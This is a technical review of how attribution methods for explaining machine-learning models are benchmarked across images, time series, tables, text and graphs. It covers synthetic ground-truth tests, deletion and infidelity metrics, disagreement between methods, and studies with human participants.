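Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on images, time series and tables with what looks like a single definition. The importance of a component $S_j$, such as a bird's wing, is the change in the trained model's output after an intervention on it:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

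This answer comes from the model, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned what the experimenter intended. The time-series model was rather poor, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, but the effect of removing a wing from its input is still a fact about that model. However, this answer defines a feature's importance as the effect of removing that feature alone, so a Shapley value that correctly divides an interaction among features can still score lower.

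The experiments start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. The species differ in their beaks, wings, tails and other parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings isn't a strange input for the network.

For the image test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They dropped three of the 50 species because these differed from others only in colour. For the time series, they traced each silhouette and recorded the outline's distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. To remove a wing from the series, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again.

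A table has no wings to remove. They used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and gave a row a positive label if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

The intervention here lowers one value by a single step. This keeps every altered row inside the range of the training data and avoids having to choose a baseline.

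The results below show how much each method's distribution of scores overlaps with the correct one, where 1 means they are identical. A dash means the researchers didn't test the method in that domain.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
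| KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows (Shapley values for stretches of time) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE (uses artificial examples near the input) | – | – | 0.784 |

RISE did best on time series and the gradient did best on tables. On silhouettes, three methods nearly tied for first, and the small lead means little because their results varied so much between images (a standard deviation of about 0.43). A second measure, which tests whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, reversed the order on silhouettes. LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored about 0.5, which is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into regions, which separates the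 bird from the background, but they didn't reliably find the parts of the bird that mattered. The best method for silhouettes therefore depends on whether the goal is to find the whole bird or a specific part, such as the wing.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues infer that different families of methods suit different kinds of data, and cite the results as support for the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. The experiment can't establish this, because too much else changed along with the data. Only LIME and KernelSHAP were run in all three domains, and the models and the units scored also differed. KernelSHAP scored every point of a time series separately and got 0.007, while T-SHAP, which also uses Shapley values, scored stretches of the series and got about 0.4.

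The most serious difference is that the intervention changed from a large one, removing a wing, to a tiny one, lowering a value by 0.01. The correct answer for such a small change is nearly the gradient itself, so the gradient's score of 0.980 was almost guaranteed and is little evidence of whether gradients suit tables.

### One row, two right answers

The formula for the tables shows how much depends on this choice. For the row $(1, 0.2, 0.2)$, the sum is about 0.62, just over the threshold. The correct shares for the sum are as follows.

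| Definition of influence | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the total, compared with zero | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Effect of lowering the value by 0.01 | 1% | 66% | 33% |

The first column contributes most of the total, but a sine curve is flat at its top, so a small decrease from 1 hardly changes the total. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives exactly the first row of the table. The gradient gives 0%, 67% and 33%, which is close to the second row. Under the overlap measure, each method scores at least 0.99 by the definition that suits it and about 0.2 by the other.

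Koenen and Wright use the first definition and reject gradients as a standard for methods that divide up an output. A contribution compared with zero is likewise a poor standard for a method that measures slopes. Explaining why the total is so high requires the first definition, but finding the smallest change that brings it back under 0.6 requires the second, which shows that the change should start with $x_2$.

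### From synthetic data to real data

These experiments are best at refuting general claims. Anyone who says that SHAP finds whatever a model relies on has to explain why about a third of its score fell outside the planted region in a test with a known correct answer. The network may have used pixels outside the region, but then the claim needs a better definition of reliance. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before trusting a method on their own model, developers train another model that has to use a known artefact and check that the method highlights it.

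A method's success in these experiments is harder to generalize to real data. The planted features are often conspicuous, whereas developers most need help with artefacts they haven't noticed. In the bird experiments, no method was reliable for the less visible changes. Simulated tables with independent columns and no interactions are also an easy test, because they leave out the conditions under which methods disagree most. A real loan table may contain both correlated columns and interactions that nobody knows about.

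Synthetic data can also contain clues that the experimenter didn't intend, as Baer (2026) warns in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that plants patterns in time series. Suppose one class contains a bump, the other contains a wave that averages zero, and the researcher rescales every series to average zero. The bump raises its series' average, so the rescaling pushes the rest of that series down. A model can now recognise the class from the background, and a method that correctly highlights the background will fail the test. Defining importance by the model's response, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

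Success on more realistic data would be more convincing, but *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between realism and knowing the right answer. One compromise is to put artificial lesions into brain scans, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* does alongside its use of the block images. The anatomy is much more varied than a noisy background, and the researchers still know where the lesions are, though they don't know which parts of the surrounding brain the network uses to recognise them.

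## Scoring methods across domains

On real data, researchers compare attribution methods using scores that need only the model and its inputs. Most of these scores are based on the idea that changing an influential feature should change the output. The designer of a score must decide how to change the feature, which features to change together and how to add up the results. Designing an attribution method requires the same decisions, so each score contains its own definition of influence.

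### Deletion curves

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output at each step. The faster the output falls, the better the method's grade. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, average the drop over all steps:

$$\text{MoRF} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and MoRF stands for "most relevant first". (Other papers report the area under the output curve, where lower is better.)

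Suppose a lender's model adds up points for income, savings and time in the current job. One applicant gets 50, 30 and 20 points, and a typical applicant gets 45, 10 and 5. Because the model is additive, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and single-feature removal all give the same scores for any given baseline. With a baseline that earns no points, the scores are 50, 30 and 20, so income ranks highest. With the typical applicant as the baseline, they are 5, 20 and 15, so income ranks lowest.

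The deletion test needs a removal rule too. It can give a removed feature no points or the typical number of points.

| Order of removal | Output if removed features earn nothing | Average drop | Output if removed features earn the typical points | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, job (zero baseline) | 100, 50, 20, 0 | 57.5 | 100, 95, 75, 60 | 17.5 |
| Savings, job, income (typical baseline) | 100, 70, 50, 0 | 45 | 100, 80, 65, 60 | 23.75 |
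| Random order, on average | 100, 66.7, 33.3, 0 | 50 | 100, 86.7, 73.3, 60 | 20 |

Each set of scores does best on the test that uses the same baseline and worse than a random order on the other test, though neither set is wrong about the model. Han and colleagues found the same effect in their life-expectancy experiment.

An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring features first. With the same removal rule, its inputs are exactly those produced by deleting the lowest-scoring features first. It can still rank methods differently from the deletion test. In the "eye" example, where one dark pixel out of four was enough, a method that highlights only one of these pixels gets a perfect insertion curve. Its deletion curve may be poor, because the output doesn't fall until all four are gone.

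Both tests use only the order of the scores, so scores of 50, 30 and 20 get the same grade as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

### Retraining and infidelity

The network's output can also fall because a damaged input is unlike its training data. Li and colleagues removed pixels from photographs in random order and got an average drop of 0.599 for a ResNet-50. Removing them in the order given by Grad-CAM produced a drop of 0.628, which is hardly better.

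The best-known remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The experimenter removes each image's highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test data, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far its accuracy falls (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*). Because the new network is trained on images with pixels removed, the altered test images are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

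But ROAR measures whether the remaining features contain enough information to predict the label, even if the original model didn't use it. If a table contains the same column twice and a model uses only the first copy, a correct attribution gives that copy all the credit. When that copy is removed, a retrained model uses the second one and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a low score. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and people often need to explain a model that they can't retrain.

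Rong and colleagues found that ROAR could rank methods differently depending on whether it removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. They attributed this to leaked information, because if the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the gap. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy estimates and skips the retraining. Duan and colleagues report that ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines when they tested it on more varied models and datasets.

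Infidelity, unlike deletion, uses the size of the scores. It makes a random change $I$ to the input and checks whether the scores $a$ predict how much the output drops:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

If $I$ sets the mass, the speed or both to zero with equal probability, starting from the car at full mass and speed, the energy always drops by 1. The Shapley scores (1/2, 1/2) predict drops of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives an infidelity of 1/6. Lower is better, and the infidelity is 1/3 for single-feature removal and 5/3 for the gradient. If $I$ instead reduces the mass, the speed or both by 1%, the ranking reverses, because the gradient's predictions are almost exact while the Shapley scores predict only a quarter to a half of the true drop.

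No standard method is guaranteed to be best by any of these measures. For the large changes, the scores (2/3, 2/3) have the lowest possible infidelity, and LIME can produce them with one particular setting of its weights. Researchers can also design methods to order features. *Learn to Rank* (2026) proposes learning the importance ranking itself. It reports better deletion and insertion scores for its method than for eight others, but one of the eight, TIS, beats it on two further measures.

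### Images and text under the same measures

M4 is the most direct attempt to apply the same measures to two domains. Li and colleagues explained the predictions of nine image networks on 5,000 photographs, and of five language models on film reviews. Besides deletion and infidelity, they used the gap between the two deletion curves (least relevant first and most relevant first), a consensus score and a test with planted patches. These are the results for one network, a ResNet-50:

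| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Gap between curves (higher) | Consensus (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Planted patches (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Every method has the best score in at least one column. The gap between curves distinguishes attribution methods from random pixels far better than deletion alone, because random removal degrades the prediction about equally in both directions.

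The consensus score is the similarity between the attribution for one network and the average attribution over many networks. It is higher for methods that find what networks have in common. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it produces the same map for every network. A faithful method would score lower on a network that works differently from the others.

Across all combinations of network and method, deletion had a correlation of about zero with consensus and only 0.29 with the gap. The gap and consensus scores correlated more strongly, at 0.58. Some of that correlation may come from differences between networks, since the calculation pools them.

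Li and colleagues also combined the measures into one score for each method and network. Grad-CAM came first on the ResNet-50, but Integrated Gradients came first on two larger versions of the same architecture. Integrated Gradients, LIME and BT (a method made for transformers) each came first on at least one of the five language models.

Some rankings also changed between domains. BT beat Integrated Gradients on all four vision transformers, but on only two of the five language models. SmoothGrad ranked last on every language model, but not on every image network. Li and colleagues suspect its noise is hard to tune when added to a language model's word representations, which would be a problem with the setting rather than with the definition.

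They also point out that LIME did well on text partly because its calculation overlaps with the deletion tests, although it did well on other measures too. They left LIME out of the image comparison because it would have scored regions of the image. The benchmark therefore has no cross-domain result for LIME, the method that other studies most often run on images, text and tables.

### A separate benchmark for tables

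M4 does not cover tabular data. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) do so in *OpenXAI*, with six methods, seven real datasets on lending, crime, income and health, and two kinds of model, logistic regression and neural networks. Their faithfulness measures include how much the prediction changes after altering the features that a method ranks highest, and how much it changes after altering the rest. They consider their methods and measures general enough for other kinds of data, but the first release supports only tables.

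Some of OpenXAI's other measures compare an attribution with a reference explanation, for example by counting shared top features. The choice of reference determines which method scores best. Using a logistic regression's coefficients favors the gradient, while using each feature's contribution compared with a baseline favors Integrated Gradients. OpenXAI also checks whether explanations are less faithful or less stable for minority groups, which matters for loan decisions but has no obvious counterpart for photographs of birds.

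Results from M4 and OpenXAI can't be compared directly. Both evaluate LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but they use different models, features and ways of altering the input. If SmoothGrad did well in one and badly in the other, the type of data would be only one of several possible reasons.

### Whether rankings hold within vision

Even within vision, benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether a ranking of methods holds in other settings. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest of these benchmarks, LATEC. It tests 17 methods with 20 measures on ordinary images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds (sets of points that outline a 3D object), using three datasets and three architectures for each kind of input. Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings generally hold across datasets and architectures but depend strongly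 on the kind of input.

LIME had the worst average rank across the faithfulness measures of the 17 methods tested on images (14.7), but the best of the 14 tested on point clouds (5.2). Klein and colleagues say that LIME's performance on images and volumes depends on how the pixels or voxels are grouped, and that good groups take a lot of time to find. The change in rank may therefore be due to the units LIME scores as well as to the data.

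They recommend expected gradients as a first choice, saying it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness. But in their own table, its average faithfulness rank for point clouds was 8 out of 14.

The measures also conflict. On images, one attention-based version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first on three faithfulness measures and last on another. For occlusion and three other methods, the measures agreed on a rank significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues therefore report how much the measures disagree alongside each average. This warning is useful, but users still can't answer their particular questions from an average rank over eleven definitions of faithfulness.

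Duan and colleagues are less optimistic about transfer. They compared eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets, and found that rankings could change greatly with the network, the dataset and the direction of removal. The choice of methods may partly explain the conflict. All eight use some form of backpropagation, so small differences can reorder them, whereas LATEC includes some methods that do badly on nearly every image dataset. Duan and colleagues also found that rankings stayed much the same at different points in a single training run, which suggests that the changes between settings are systematic.

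*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on a ResNet and seven transformer-based networks. The average correlation between the rankings for two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect transfer. It fell to 0.17 between the ResNet and a network that uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM was mostly responsible for the largest changes, ranking at or near the top on most of the networks but last on the network with this form of attention. This partly agrees with LATEC, where results were generally stable across architectures except for Grad-CAM and its relatives.

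However, that correlation measures *localisation*, meaning whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. A random pixel would pass about 61% of the time because the boxes are large. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on one transformer, yet only 51% of its attribution lay on the object itself. The test also assumes that the network uses the object, so a method would fail if it correctly showed that the network relied on a watermark in the background.

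Nishankar and colleagues also used *faithfulness correlation*, which removes random groups of pixels and measures whether their scores correlate with the change in output. The averages for all methods were close to zero, and a statistical test found no consistent differences between methods across the eight networks (p = 0.57). They describe the measure as statistical noise because it varies so much from image to image. That description is too strong if each average covers 1,000 separate images, because the standard error would then be below 0.01, while the averages range from −0.07 to 0.09. The test also doesn't rule out real differences between methods on individual networks.

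### How much methods disagree

A simpler comparison is to run several methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree, which requires no measure of quality. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists about what they would count as disagreement. Most said that methods disagree when they give different top features, rank the features in a different order or give a feature a different sign. All but one thought the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

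Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and used them to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal-risk and credit tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the seven-column criminal-risk table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. For news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in each position for under 10% of the top ranks. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey attribute a median below 0.5 to this study, a single figure that does not reflect most of that variation.

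The difference between slopes and contributions explains part of the pattern. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair reports slopes and the second reports contributions. In the linear loan model, for example, income has a slope of 2 and a contribution of 100.

Agreement figures for different domains are hard to compare because chance agreement varies. The criminal-risk table has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top features on average. For the news articles, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, so random rankings would share only 25%. The chance that two random rankings put the same feature at a given rank is 14% for the table and 2% for the articles. A lower figure for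 the articles may therefore reflect more agreement beyond chance than a higher figure for the table.

For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions, while the gradient-based methods scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues take the gap between 0.90 and 0.001 as a sign that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, but the gap could also come from the difference in methods.

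In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners (24 elsewhere in the paper) saw pairs of conflicting explanations, and there was little consensus about which to trust. Participants chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that two attribution methods give more similar explanations. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement from training doesn't show that either method answers the user's question.

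### The argument against task-independent explainers

Chaszczewicz uses this kind of evidence to argue that no current method is reliable regardless of the task. She finds the same pattern for images, text and graphs. Researchers introduce a method with a simple demonstration, later experiments cast doubt on it, and further experiments contradict each other, so users still don't know when the method works. Her examples include the disputes over random-weight tests and attention.

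Her third case is networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. GNNExplainer, the first explanation method made for them, searches for a small part of the graph that drives the prediction. Its inventors planted shapes, such as a "house" of five nodes, in random graphs and checked whether the method found them. Faber and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a network might not use a planted shape, for example if it outputs class A by default and responds only to evidence of class B.

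Later benchmarks tried to do better, with these results:

- Agarwal and colleagues found that SubgraphX, a method made for graphs, did best on synthetic graphs, while gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets.
- Amara and colleagues found that simple gradients did best overall on ten real datasets. They drew up a decision tree for choosing a method, but the best method on a new dataset wasn't anywhere in the tree.
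- Yuan and colleagues found that SubgraphX clearly beat the alternatives on another set of real data.
- Warmsley and colleagues found that gradient-based methods did best at explaining malware detection.
- Longa and colleagues found that the best method changed with the dataset and the network's architecture.

These results are good evidence against choosing a method by its place on one leaderboard, but they don't prove that a general definition is impossible. The studies used different measures, networks and sets of methods, which could explain some of the conflict. Chaszczewicz's practical point still holds, because a user with a new dataset can't tell from these benchmarks which result will apply. She recommends designing a method for one real task and testing it there, and treating an explanation as another black box if it has no guarantee relevant to the task.

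### Studies with people

Chaszczewicz regards studies of experts at work as the best kind of test. These studies measure whether an explanation helps someone, which deletion curves cannot measure, but their results also depend on the task and how people see the scores.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In one test, participants studied examples of predictions with explanations, then predicted the model's output on new inputs without explanations. In another, they saw one prediction with its explanation and predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input. LIME clearly helped with tabular income data but not with film reviews. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

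This is some of the most direct evidence that one method can be useful in one domain and not in another. It doesn't show that influence means something different in text, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. A table has the same few columns in every row, so a participant can learn that a certain level of education makes one prediction more likely. Reviews rarely repeat the same important words, and a reader can often guess the sentiment without help.

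Two studies of credit card fraud show that such results can be fragile even within one domain. According to Chaszczewicz, both studied the same problem with the same group of experts. Jesus and colleagues (2021) reported better results when the experts had explanations as well as the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) changed the set-up slightly and found no significant difference. These conclusions conflict, but the second doesn't rule out a benefit, since a study can miss a real one if it is too small or too noisy.

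Chaszczewicz also criticises a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's predictions and explanations than when they saw neither. The study had no condition in which they saw only the predictions, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

A correct score can also mislead because of how it is displayed. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 short reviews with random intensities and told 50 crowdworkers that the colours showed importance to a model. The workers then rated how important one word in each review had been, from 1 to 7. Random intensities made it possible to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

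The 7,500 ratings depended on much more than the colour. People rated short words lower, and rated words in short sentences or with strong sentiment higher. Capital letters, position and the number of examples already seen also affected the ratings. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German text and with real Integrated Gradients scores, and again found distortions. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because the coloured area no longer grew with the length of the word.

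Explanations of tables often use bar charts, while explanations of text and images use coloured maps. If a comparison between domains found that people understood the explanations of tables better, the bar charts could be the reason.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison has to start from one question that makes sense in every domain, such as which parts of an input would change the prediction most if something typical replaced them. If users want to know which features are related to a disease, a removal test isn't enough. Haufe and colleagues point out that it also credits suppressor variables.

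The comparison should use the same kind of network in each domain and divide every input into the same number of units, say 12 image regions, 12 phrases and 12 columns. Every method should score the same units. The test should remove units in as similar a way as possible across domains, such as by replacing them with units from another example. Repeating the test with a second removal rule would show whether a method wins only when the test uses the same baseline as the method.

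Raw results still wouldn't be comparable, because removing a phrase may change a prediction more than removing a column. One solution is to place each method between a random order and the best possible order:

$$\frac{\text{method's average drop} - \text{random order's average drop}}{\text{best order's average drop} - \text{random order's average drop}}$$

In the loan example, the order that uses the same baseline as the test scores 1 and the other order scores −0.67. These scores are the same under both removal rules, although the raw drops differ by more than a factor of two. Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so running the model once on each is enough to find the best order exactly. This would be impossible for an image with thousands of pixels, which is another reason to score larger units.

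Researchers should report each measure separately, with its chance level and the results for each dataset and network. Sarpong and Commey's checklist already includes the attribution's baseline, units and random seeds, and a comparison must include the same details for the test. If people take part, they should see the same kind of display in every domain, and some should see the model's predictions without any explanation.
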